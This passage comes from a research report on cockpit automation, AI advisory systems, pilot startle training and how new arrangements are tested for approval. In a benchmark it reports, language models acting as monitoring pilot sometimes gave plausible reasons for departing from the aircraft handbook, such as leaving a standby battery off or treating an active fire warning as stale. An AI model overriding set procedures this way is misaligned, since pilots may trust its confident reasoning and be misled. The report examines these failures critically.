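| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the recommendations group was significantly worse than the plain-table group at Hanover, and groups of eight are too small to rank the other designs. But six out of eight is troubling, especially as the pilots had time to think about traffic, as most of the plain-table group did.

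Even the hints influenced pilots' choices. The display marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots tended to avoid those airports although they thought the runways were fine.

Hints seemed to help most when a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots who had hints before the emergency and recommendations during it decided 82 seconds faster than those who had only the recommendations, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.07). Many of them had already chosen Casablanca for urgent cases, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. This is a good argument for starting the teamwork in quiet periods. Starting then gives pilots something useful to think about and leaves them less to read later.

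The interviews gave similar results. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was seeing a lot of information quickly in one place, which fits Endsley's advice to support the pilot's understanding first.

### Where Europe draws the lines

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship with the user. The examples in the last column apply its definitions to the diversion.

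| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, information automation | Gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with the user or feeding into decisions | Sorting archived weather reports |
| 1, augmentation and assistance | Supports a person's gathering of information, analysis or decisions | Ranking airports for the pilots |
| 2, cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | Carrying out its share of a play while the pilots supervise |
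| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Choosing an airport and flying there |

The levels also have finer divisions. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publication Halldale, describes Level 1B as cognitive assistance with decisions. An online essay, *easa ai concept paper*, explains that a Level 2A system helps a person reach their own goal. At Level 2B, which EASA also calls teaming, the person and the machine pursue a shared goal. At Level 3A someone can still intervene remotely, and at 3B no human is involved.

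By these definitions, much of what NASA called teaming is only Level 1, because the diversion program recommends and the operator decides. The level depends on whether the machine makes decisions or acts by itself, not on whether its manufacturer calls it a teammate.

EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit them into the rules for each part of aviation. For Level 3, EASA has so far proposed guidance that explores operations where the human is remote or absent.

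### Do explanations cost too much time?

Two-way communication and transparency both give operators more to read or hear, which is a problem during an emergency. On Qantas flight 32, for example, adding a paragraph of reasons to each checklist would have made the crew's situation worse.

Proponents can reply that a good colleague leaves out what you already know. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested an assistant that did this with 114 members of the public, who watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones. Before each scene, participants read a briefing that covered either most or few of the problems to come. An ordinary assistant then announced each problem in full, in the order they arose, while the other kept track of what the participant had been told and shortened its alerts accordingly.

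It chose its words by weighing clarity against speaking time. In simplified form, the value of a message is

log(probability that the listener understands it correctly) − cost of saying it.

Suppose "battery low" could refer to drone 2 or drone 3, and the right answer is drone 3. A listener whose briefing mentioned drone 3 might have a 90% chance of getting it right, and a listener with no briefing a 50% chance. Naming the drone removes the doubt but costs an extra 0.3. Using natural logarithms and ignoring the cost that both messages share, the choice looks like this:

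| Listener | Value of "battery low" | Value of "drone 3, battery low" | Better message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a problem with drone 3 | −0.11 | −0.30 | The short one |
| Has no idea which drone | −0.69 | −0.30 | The full one |

The assistant also planned ahead, saving time on expected problems so that it could announce unexpected ones. People who worked with it caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for those with the ordinary assistant. The gain was largest when the briefing had covered few of the problems (86.0% against 74.5%). The short alerts averaged 1.7 seconds instead of 2.8, and people still found the right problem 95% of the time, compared with 98% for full alerts. They did not rate the task as more mentally demanding.

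So automation can tell people what they need without telling them more. But the experimenters controlled what each participant knew, which gave the program an advantage that a cockpit assistant would lack. An assistant that wrongly assumed a pilot had noticed an iced-up probe would leave out the most important word. Participants' picture of the scene was also no more accurate afterwards, which matters if the emergency continues. And in an unanticipated event, the pilot and the assistant share little knowledge that would make a short message clear.

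A sensible compromise is for the automation to announce the cause in a few words, such as the blocked probes on Air France flight 447, and keep the reasons available for anyone who wants them.

### Cockpit assistants built on language models

Fixed plays cover only the events that designers prepare for. Language models might give useful advice about a combination of faults that nobody wrote a play for. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to a flight simulator. It combines live flight data and weather with passages from the aircraft's manuals to recommend what to do in an emergency.

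Yuan and colleagues' benchmark gives the clearest indication of how often such advice would be right. They had 12 models act as the monitoring pilot in 73 emergency tasks on two types of light aircraft. The models read instruments and set switches in a simulated cockpit, and each attempted every task three times. To succeed, a model had to meet every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule.

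The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its attempts and completed 53.4% of the tasks on all three attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would be 0.726³, or about 38%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which helps somewhat because testing can identify tasks to keep away from a model. Still, across all 12 models, 31% of the model-task pairs had both successes and failures, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence that a model can do a task reliably.

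Two-thirds of the failed attempts achieved the essential results but left other steps undone. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of its attempts. But some mistakes were worrying. One model treated an active electrical-fire warning as probably left over from a fire that was already out.

These figures do not predict how a real product would perform. The models had no emergency checklist to consult, and newer models would probably do better. There was also no human pilot who might catch a mistake or be misled by one.

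*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive guidance with eight pilots, who worked through preflight checks for a Black Hawk helicopter in virtual reality. A language model chose whether to guide them with text, sound or a virtual hand pointing at the next control, based partly on blood oxygen levels measured in their brains. The pilots made about 36% fewer errors with the ordinary checklist than with the adaptive guidance. They made about as many errors with the adaptive guidance as when the form of guidance was chosen at random.

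The paper's abstract reports shorter completion times, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wen and colleagues suggest that pilots may have concentrated less when they had tips to follow. The study involved only eight pilots doing a routine task on the ground, so it is weak evidence about emergencies. Several pilots praised the assistant in interviews, however, which shows that an assistant people enjoy using can fail to improve their work.

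Researchers can now also measure some of a second pilot's social skills in AI models. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in small teams with other AI models and a scripted teammate. In one kind of task, a senior teammate became absorbed in a minor problem as the main deadline approached, much as the crew of Eastern flight 401 did with their light. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic got the team back on track in 67% to 94% of their attempts.

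The models were worse at noticing how a teammate was coping. When a teammate who held an important fact became upset and withdrew, they succeeded in only 37% to 56% of attempts. All the tests used written conversation and involved no people. Reminding a scripted colleague about a deadline is also much easier than getting through to a pilot who has stopped hearing alarms.

### Trust that the assistant has not earned

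Fluent advice can sound just as confident when it is wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, models often produced reasons for ignoring the handbook, and these reasons made sense as general knowledge but were wrong for that aircraft. One model left a standby battery off because the battery had been part of the fire procedure, although the handbook said to turn it back on. A pilot who checked only whether the reasoning sounded sensible might well have accepted it.

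Several models made the same plausible mistakes, concentrated in 20 of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its attempts at those tasks and 80% of its attempts at a comparison set. Asking a second model for its opinion may therefore provide less protection than it seems to, because both models can make the same mistake, just as identical probes can fail together.

Explanations often make people, even experts, more likely to follow wrong recommendations, according to Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier studies. This weakens the argument by proponents of transparency that showing pilots a system's reasons lets them reject bad advice. Showing the system's confidence has worked better, but it requires calibration, meaning that about 90% of recommendations labelled 90% certain turn out to be right. A system can easily be wrong with high confidence, particularly in situations unlike those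 used to develop it.

A more promising approach is for the machine to show its ranking only after the pilots have entered their choice, as in the teaming design above. One captain in the diversion study said he similarly waits for the first officer to speak before giving his own preference, because a junior colleague will otherwise tend to agree. However, people in earlier experiments disliked waiting for advice, and they got no help while deciding. Continuous hints would give them some help, though the red runway markings show that hints can also mislead.

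This method suits a diversion, where the pilots usually have minutes to decide, but a collision warning leaves no time for independent opinions.

### Is "teammate" the right word?

A human second pilot shares the danger, answers for their mistakes and can change their mind about what the flight is for, which no cockpit program does in the same sense. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should aim for powerful tools under human control, and that imitating a teammate leads them towards the wrong features. A tool that displays the message "I'm worried about the fuel" may seem friendlier than a fuel gauge but be no more accurate.

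*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) warns that coordination between a system and its operator may also create new sources of failure. For example, if a checklist divides tasks between the pilot and the machine, each task needs a clear owner, and the pilot needs to know when the machine has not finished its tasks.

Proponents can answer that "team member" is shorthand for a set of behaviours that are useful whatever we call the machine. NASA's operators kept authority over every diversion, and they did not need to believe that the program had feelings to use their station. There is also some evidence that people do not automatically treat a fluent machine as a colleague. Das and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT instead of a person, even though they rated ChatGPT as highly capable.

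That combination is awkward in a cockpit, where pilots might overrate an assistant's competence and still fail to take its hints. We don't yet know how common this would be in daily use, because most of the research comes from laboratories. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, report this limitation for an earlier review of 76 teaming studies.

Designing automation to behave like a team member is easier to defend than calling it a teammate. A reviewer can check whether the system warns the operator before it reaches its limits, whether the operator can redirect it in one step, and whether it holds its messages while the operator is busy. The label doesn't help with these checks, and it could lead a pilot to assume that someone else is watching the fuel.

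## Preparing people for startle and surprise

Even when automation warns early and explains itself, operators will sometimes face something nobody expected. Their response in the first minute then depends largely on training. Airlines train pilots thoroughly for emergencies, but mainly for those with a known cause and a written procedure. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US aviation regulator, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that this approach is reaching its limits, because an advanced aircraft can get into more situations than anyone can list in if-then checklists.

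### Replacing a wrong picture under stress

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) explains the difficulty with a model based on frames. A frame is what a person knows from experience about how a kind of situation usually develops, where to look and what to do. A pilot with a frame for the climb after takeoff doesn't have to work these things out each time.

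A pilot is surprised when something doesn't fit their frame. They then have to adjust or replace the frame, which is called reframing in the model. If the event also looks dangerous, it may startle the pilot, and stress follows.

Reframing takes deliberate effort. The pilot has to hold possible explanations in mind and look for instrument readings that would distinguish them. Stress interferes with this by occupying working memory and drawing attention to whatever is loudest or brightest. Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023), in *Easy as ABC*, add that a failed attempt to reframe may increase stress, which makes the next attempt harder and can leave a pilot stuck.

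The pilot flying on flight 447 may have been stuck in this way. If he took the shaking for a sign of excessive speed, he had to find a different explanation while an alarm was sounding.

A mistaken understanding of the situation can cause errors even without startle. Researchers at Delft University of Technology misled people who were not pilots about which way an aircraft was banking, then asked them to level the wings. Some misread the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the bank, and steered the wrong way. They reacted too quickly for overwhelming stress to be the cause. Calming them would not have helped, because they were acting on a false belief about the bank.

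*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the startle reflex reaches the facial muscles in about 14 milliseconds. Startle disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and it can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. On flight 447, impairment of that length could have covered most or all of the time before the long stall warning. Surprise has no typical duration, and it lasts longer the more a person's expectations have to change.

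### What startle costs in attention

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Two scenarios were normal, and the other six included a lightning strike, an engine failure, a blank main display and a piece of cargo that slid towards the tail and pitched the nose up violently.

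While flying, the pilots heard a digit every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Slow answers suggested that flying was taking up most of their attention. After each scenario, they rated their startle and surprise on separate scales from 1 to 5.

Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on the startle rating (p = 0.005), after the researchers adjusted for differences between pilots and scenarios. The researchers found no separate effect of surprise on speed, and neither rating had a significant effect on accuracy.

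The full range of the startle scale therefore corresponds to 4 × 49 = 196 milliseconds. The engine failure slowed answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal takeoff, even after the researchers accounted for startle. Struggling with the controls may have taken up at least as much of the pilots' attention as startle did. Chen and colleagues could not isolate this effect, because each scenario either always required the pilots to struggle with the controls or never did.

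The paper lists several other limits. The pilots knew that nothing could hurt them, so their startle was probably milder than in a real emergency. They rated their own reactions, and people interpret questionnaire items differently. Each pilot flew without a colleague. The listening task may also have been too easy to reveal a loss of accuracy.

The averages also leave out digits that pilots failed to answer, and pilots missed more of them just after the event. So 49 milliseconds may be too low for the moments when startle impaired pilots most. But pilots gave their ratings after each scenario, and those who had struggled may have remembered more startle than they felt.

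Surprise may still be harmful, because the clicking measured how much attention pilots had left, not whether they understood the problem. A pilot can click promptly while completely misunderstanding why the nose is rising. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much reframing.

### Familiar emergencies at unfamiliar moments

Surprise matters more when the pilot has to recognise the emergency before responding. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, presented airline pilots with emergencies from their regular training, both in the familiar form and unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot. They had practised the responses many times, but apparently had little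 practice in recognising when to use them.

Practising a procedure shortly beforehand doesn't ensure that pilots will follow it when surprised. In another Delft experiment, twenty pilots practised recovering from a stall and then met one in the simulator. They followed the procedure significantly less closely when the stall was unexpected. Whether or not they expected it, all twenty rolled the wings level without first lowering the nose, which the procedure prioritised.

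That result is a warning for *upset recovery training*, which teaches pilots to bring an aircraft back from extreme angles, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees. European and US regulators have added startle and surprise to this training. Hancock and colleagues recommend that pilots practise recovery until it takes little conscious effort and learn the cues that call for it. Both are necessary, because a pilot who has perfected the recovery but misreads the situation will carry out the wrong manoeuvre.

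### Varied practice, and practice in thinking

The obvious way to train pilots to recognise problems is to stop telling them what is coming. The Delft researchers tested this with two groups of ten pilots practising how to control an aircraft with more thrust on one side than the other. One group faced the problems in varying circumstances and in mixed order, with little advance information. The other practised the same responses in constant circumstances, one type at a time, and always knew what would happen.

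Both groups then faced a new problem to which the same principles applied. The pilots with varied practice were more likely to use what they had learned, and more of them landed successfully. This is better evidence than most training studies provide, because the comparison group also trained and neither group had practised the test problem. But the study tested only twenty pilots on one problem, which is limited evidence for redesigning an airline's programme.

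Another proposal is to have pilots fly by hand more often. Bainbridge expected both manual skill and working knowledge to fade with disuse, but they may not fade equally. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Casner, Schooler and two colleagues, found that airline pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with hand-flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

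Pilots who hand-fly for an hour with the map and flight computer still on may therefore be practising the skill that needs practice least. A better exercise would have them work out where they are, what comes next and which reading to distrust. However, the 2014 study measured how well pilots had retained their skills and did not test whether such exercises restore lost ones.

Experience alone can't reliably replace practice. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, pilots with more flying hours slowed down less on the listening task, but they were also older, so the difference can't be attributed to flying hours alone. Hancock and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which some pilots with few hours drew on past experience to manage an unexpected event, while some with many hours did not. They suggest teaching pilots how to connect a new situation with earlier ones.

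### When a calming routine gets in the way

Varied scenarios still cover only what trainers can imagine. A short routine for the first moments of a surprise could in principle help even in an event nobody has thought of. In most versions, the pilot takes a deep breath and then looks around the instruments. These routines are meant to reduce stress and delay the diagnosis until the pilot has seen the whole situation.

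Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a routine called COOL:

1. *Calm down*: breathe deeply, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
2. *Observe*: call out the basic readings and what the aircraft is doing.
3. *Outline*: say what the problem seems to be.
4. *Lead*: make a plan and carry it out.

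Twelve airline pilots learned and practised COOL, while twelve others flew the same practice scenarios without it. All 24 then flew alone through four emergencies in a simulated light aircraft, and the researchers checked their actions against lists of sensible responses.

| What the researchers checked | Average share of criteria met with COOL | Average share met without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying, such as stopping a roll | 55% | 78% |
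| Finding the cause | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions, such as allowing a longer final approach | 60% | 34% |

COOL hindered pilots' flying just after the event (p = 0.023) but helped them plan and make later decisions (p = 0.005). Both differences were statistically significant.

In the cargo scenario, for example, the nose rose sharply after takeoff, and pilots had to push it down at once. Five of the eight COOL pilots with usable recordings for this event began calling out readings before they had recovered. One took a deep breath, then reported that the nose was above 30 degrees and still rising, and that a stall warning was sounding. The researchers had told all the pilots beforehand that flying the aircraft came first, and the pilots had agreed.

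The routine clearly distracted pilots in this scenario, but it may not explain all the poor flying. When a flap stuck on one wing, four of the twelve COOL pilots let the aircraft bank beyond 40 degrees, compared with none of the others. Recordings survive for two of those four, and neither pilot had started calling out readings before recovering. The pilots also knew that the experiment was about the routine, had only just learned it and had a reminder of its steps attached to the control column. Both the harm and the benefit would probably be smaller in an airline.

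COOL pilots were more cautious about what they didn't understand. For example, eight of them avoided extending the flaps fully after the flap failure, compared with five of the others. The benefit did not come from better diagnosis, since nobody in either group identified the shifted cargo. The routine didn't measurably calm the pilots either. COOL pilots reported slightly more anxiety, though the difference was not significant. The useful part may therefore have been taking stock before making a plan, with the breathing contributing little.

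### Putting the flying first

Piras and colleagues shortened the routine to *Aviate, Breathe, Check* (ABC), which makes flying the first step. Pilots stabilise the aircraft, then relax, then look over the instruments without having to call out the readings. Thirteen of the 25 airline pilots in the study learned the routine.

ABC had no significant effect on stress, mental effort or performance. In the cargo scenario, pilots rated its usefulness at 7.0 out of 10, compared with the 5.2 that other pilots had given COOL, but the ratings did not differ significantly in the flap scenario. The COOL pilots had used a five-point scale, so the comparison apparently depends on converting their answers.

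The trial did not show whether putting *Aviate* first removed the delay in urgent actions, which is the most important question. The only performance measure that Piras and colleagues compared was whether pilots avoided the normal landing flaps after the failure, and that decision comes later. Putting *Aviate* first is still sensible, because a pilot who stabilises the aircraft first loses little by doing the breathing step ten seconds later.

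Unlike these lone pilots, airline pilots have a colleague who can help them. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, developed a routine with the airline KLM and describes it in *Startle Effect Management* (2018). NLR had earlier worked on MAN4GEN, a European project on how airline crews handle unexpected events. In the KLM routine, a pilot pushes back into the seat, breathes, relaxes and asks the other pilot by name how they are. Both then say what they see, hear, feel and smell before either interprets it. The trainers made exceptions for actions needed immediately to protect the pilots or control the flight path.

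Among the 19 pilots whom instructors had assessed before any training, the share who called out observations before interpreting them rose from 42% to 84%, the only statistically significant improvement. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the before and after tests used different emergencies, so the routine may not account for the whole improvement.

Pilots used the physical steps less by the end of the same session. The share who breathed deeply fell from 71% after the classroom lesson to 50% at the end of the simulator training. Two months later, 18 participants answered a questionnaire. Half had experienced a startling or surprising event since the course, but only one had used the routine to control their emotions during it. The pilots had rated the training 8.3 out of 10, and most had said they would use what they learned, so their approval poorly predicted what they would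 do.

A routine can also be so simple that pilots ignore it. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) tried one during airline training in which pilots slowly turned their heads from the side window, across the instruments, to their colleague. Very few used it in the surprising scenario that followed, but the movement itself may not be the reason, because they had received less explanation and practice than the COOL pilots.

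NLR's *Protect your pilots against startle and surprise*, which promotes its course to other airlines, reports that KLM has adopted the training across all its fleets. Most evidence from daily flying still comes from pilots' own accounts. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* reports that pilots found such a method useful and felt less stress with it, but often did only some of the steps. They considered checking on their colleague and understanding the situation most important, but felt an urge to act instead and had difficulty recognising startle and surprise.

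Startled people have to recognise that they are startled before they can begin the routine, which is difficult. A colleague may notice more easily. It would also help to tie the start of the routine to something visible, such as a steady height and speed, so that pilots don't have to judge their own state of mind. The routine could suit a control-room operator who has several minutes to respond, but not a driver with five seconds to brake.

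### A sample session

NLR fitted its course into three hours, divided between classroom and simulator, because more than four hours would cost most airlines too much. The session below, which nobody has tested as a whole, keeps that length and several of NLR's exercises, and adds the hand-flying, the navigation problem and the less predictable events.

| Minutes | What the crew does | What the instructor looks for |
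|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Take a reaction test that the instructor interrupts with a surprise | Whether they notice the effect on themselves |
| 15–35 | Discuss surprising events from their own flights | What they first believed, and what changed their minds |
| 35–60 | Learn a short routine and rehearse when not to use it | Whether they can name the actions that come first |
| 60–90 | Work out an aircraft's position from a few readings, one of them false | Whether they find the false reading |
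| 90–105 | Fly an arrival by hand without the map display, with no failure | Whether they keep track of position and the next step |
| 105–120 | Recover from a sudden upset | Whether recovery comes before the routine |
| 120–135 | Fly with an airspeed reading that slowly drifts | When they begin to doubt it, and what they check it against |
| 135–145 | Respond when one pilot, secretly briefed, suggests descending too early | Whether the other pilot objects |
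| 145–160 | Handle a familiar fault at an unusual moment | Whether they recognise it without the usual setting |
| 160–180 | Replay the events and explain their reasoning | When each pilot's explanation changed |

The pilot who is not flying should call out the readings, which leaves the other free to control the aircraft. Some pilots in the COOL trial suggested this themselves. In the upset exercise, the instructor should stop any crew that starts the routine too early and have them repeat the recovery. The drifting-airspeed exercise allows more time, so the instructor can let the crew pursue a wrong explanation until they find the evidence against it.

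Instructors should also say at the start that a simulator will not truly frighten anyone. One pilot in NLR's first session expected extreme scenarios, was disappointed and rejected the method. Later groups got this explanation in advance. The steps faded quickly in NLR's trial, so one session a year is unlikely to be enough. Instructors would have to include the routine in other simulator training as well.

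### Signs that the session has become predictable

Any good scenario wears out. Airlines want every crew to fly the same exercise so that they can compare results, and pilots tell their colleagues what to expect. After flight 447, the BEA criticised training exercises as repetitive and well known to crews. An instructor can look for several signs:

- Crews discuss the fault, or prepare for it, before anything has gone wrong.
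- They name the cause from the first symptom and check nothing else.
- Nearly all of them respond in the same way and after about the same delay.
- They begin the calming routine at the same point in every exercise, even while the aircraft still needs urgent control.
- On a flight without a failure, they keep looking for one.

Fast, uniform responses can also mean that the training has worked. The instructor can check this by changing the setting and keeping the fault. Suppose crews took 40 seconds to identify a failed speed sensor last year and take 15 seconds now. The instructor moves the failure from cruise to descent and removes the message that usually comes first. If crews still take about 15 seconds, they have learned to recognise the fault, but a return to 40 seconds means they have learned only the original scenario.

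Drawing events at random from a list helps less than it seems. A list of eight events gives 56 sets of three, but a pilot who meets three new events each time will have seen all eight by the third session. Varying the phase of flight, the weather, the first symptom and the colleague's behaviour keeps the same eight events unfamiliar for much longer. Some sessions should also include a flight on which nothing fails, so that crews cannot assume that a simulator flight means something will go wrong.

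## Testing the arrangement before approving it

Instructors can make a familiar fault less predictable by changing the circumstances in which it occurs. Testing a new system for approval is harder, because the approver needs to know how operators will respond the first time they face a fault, and each person can be tested for that only once.

### One surprise per crew

After one failure, participants expect another, and in the driving experiments people took over about a second faster the second time. A trial that puts ten crews through six events each produces sixty responses, but only ten come from crews that had not yet seen anything go wrong.

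Even the first event is only a partial surprise, because volunteers know that simulator sessions usually include one. To weaken that expectation, researchers can hide the purpose of the trial, let an hour or more pass before the event, and include sessions in which nothing fails. The volunteers may still not be typical of the people who will use the system. Pilots who volunteer may be keener or more confident than their colleagues, and if the subject is contested, some may take part to promote their own view.

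### What a run of successes proves

Suppose each crew has the same chance *p* of mishandling an event. The chance that *n* crews all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 11%, all of 26 crews will succeed about one time in twenty. A trial in which none of 26 crews fails therefore still allows, at the usual 95% confidence, a true failure rate of about 11%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a perfect result leaves open:

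| Crews tested, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For larger trials, 3/*n* is a good approximation. For example, none of the 26 low-trust drivers in the Swedish test-track experiment crashed, but the true crash rate among such drivers could still be 11%.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 crews without a failure, or 93 with no more than one. The tester has to choose between these plans before starting, because adding crews after a disappointing result until the figures improve would make the 95% confidence level meaningless.

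A failure rate of 5% can be far too high for an airline. Suppose the event happens on one flight in 100,000 and every mishandled event is fatal. The event would cause one fatal accident in 2 million flights. In 2025 airlines had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or about one in 4.8 million from all causes. So a test that 59 crews all passed could not rule out that this event alone would more than triple the fatal accident rate.

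Showing that a new arrangement is as safe as the old one takes even more crews. Suppose two-pilot crews mishandle an event 5% of the time, and a regulator wants 95% confidence that the new arrangement is no more than 5 percentage points worse. If the two arrangements are equally safe, the trial needs about 235 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

Small trials are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If a flaw trips up 30% of crews, a trial with nine crews has a 96% chance of revealing it. If it trips up 5%, the chance is only 37%. A trial of this size can therefore give good reasons to change a design, but the absence of problems in it isn't a good reason to approve one.

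### How the 737 MAX's designers expected pilots to respond

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed the danger of assuming how operators will respond without properly testing that assumption. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, a sensor overstated the wing's angle to the air. MCAS, a system Boeing had added to adjust how the aircraft handled near a stall, relied on that one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

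The NTSB examined Boeing's safety assessment and made seven recommendations in September 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted nose-down movement, pull back on the control column, then trim away the extra force and, if necessary, carry out a memorised procedure that cuts power to the tail's motor. Boeing therefore rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two categories below "catastrophic".

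A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that official guidance also allowed manufacturers to assume pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. At low speed, MCAS moved the tail by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so the unwanted movement would reach about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 by ten. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

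Boeing had tested pilots' response in a simulator, but the test moved the tail without simulating the faulty sensor. In the real events, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each alert pointed to a different problem with its own procedure. The pilots faced these alerts along with the nose-down movement, which stopped whenever they trimmed against it and so did not look like the continuous runaway they had learned to recognise.

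The NTSB found that pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on either accident flight or on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault. Boeing's test showed only how pilots respond to an unexplained tail movement when nothing else is wrong. A valid test has to start with the underlying fault and include all of its effects in the cockpit.

The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider how all the alerts from a failure affect pilots' responses, and to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about those responses. It also asked for standards for tools that help pilots diagnose a failure. Such tools would also have helped the crew of flight 447.

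Regulators and lawmakers have since made several changes:

- Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and limited it to one push per event. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe had crews with different levels of experience try the new procedures in a simulator.
- The US Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the regulator about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail.
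- The same law set a deadline after which new airliners would need an alerting system that ranks warnings, cautions and advisories. In 2022 Congress exempted the last two versions of the MAX. In return, it required an additional check on the angle reading and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, with retrofits for earlier MAX aircraft.
- In 2024 the FAA updated its general rules on how manufacturers assess the safety of aircraft systems.

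The disclosure requirement is probably the most useful of these for testing, because a regulator can't ask for a realistic test of a system it doesn't know about. Checking assumptions about pilots has gone more slowly. The FAA has commissioned research on this, including reviews by Hancock and colleagues and by Chandra and colleagues, but neither the 2020 law nor the 2024 rule specifies how many ordinary crews a manufacturer must test without warning.

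### Leaving one pilot alone in cruise

European regulators looked for evidence on one-pilot cruise before any airline tried it. Under *extended minimum crew operations*, or eMCO, one airline pilot would stay at the controls during part of the cruise while the other sleeps. Both would be on duty for takeoff and landing. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to EASA between 2019 and 2022 to have large aircraft approved for eMCO.

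EASA commissioned a study of whether having one pilot on duty during cruise could be as safe as having two. NLR, the Dutch centre that had developed KLM's startle training, led the study, working with the German Aerospace Centre (DLR). The researchers ran two simulator experiments, each with a rest period of up to 150 minutes.

| | A320 experiment | A350 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 5 | 9 |
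| Pilot who rested | The first officer, asleep in the cockpit seat | Usually the captain, awake outside the simulator |
| What the crews knew | Nobody told them the rest might end early | They knew that it would |
| Events | The destination closes, then an engine catches fire | A passenger falls ill; on another flight, two hydraulic systems fail |
| Comparison with two pilots on duty throughout | None | None |

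### The A320 experiment: boredom, fatigue and a fire

The A320 experiment is the better test of surprise and sleep, but it is very small. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) planned to have ten crews fly both with and without an interrupted rest (*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*). After ten months of recruiting, they had only five crews, so each flew once. Two crews completed the rest period, and three had it cut short after 67 minutes.

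The lone pilots became bored and tired. In the two uninterrupted flights, their average sleepiness reached 8.5 out of 9 after an hour and a half alone, and their boredom reached 6 out of 7. Several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. According to the study's final report, 80% of crews reported high fatigue, which means four of the five lone pilots.

Being alone may not have caused all of that fatigue. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep, and the lone pilots could not have coffee or food during the flight. The study had no two-pilot group for comparison, so the researchers could not separate the effect of being alone from that of being awake so early. But some of the pilots' accounts point to the arrangement itself. They moved less and contacted the cabin less often than they wanted to, for fear of waking their colleague. One said that in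 an emergency the lone pilot might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

Three minutes after the news that the destination had closed, an engine caught fire. In the interrupted flights, the resting pilots had then been awake for about four minutes. All the crews dealt with the fire, and the woken crews took about as long as the others over the urgent steps:

| Average time from the start of the fire | Resting pilot just woken (3 crews) | Resting pilot long awake (2 crews) |
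|---|---|---|
| Press the engine's fire button | 1.0 minute | 0.9 minutes |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Release the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

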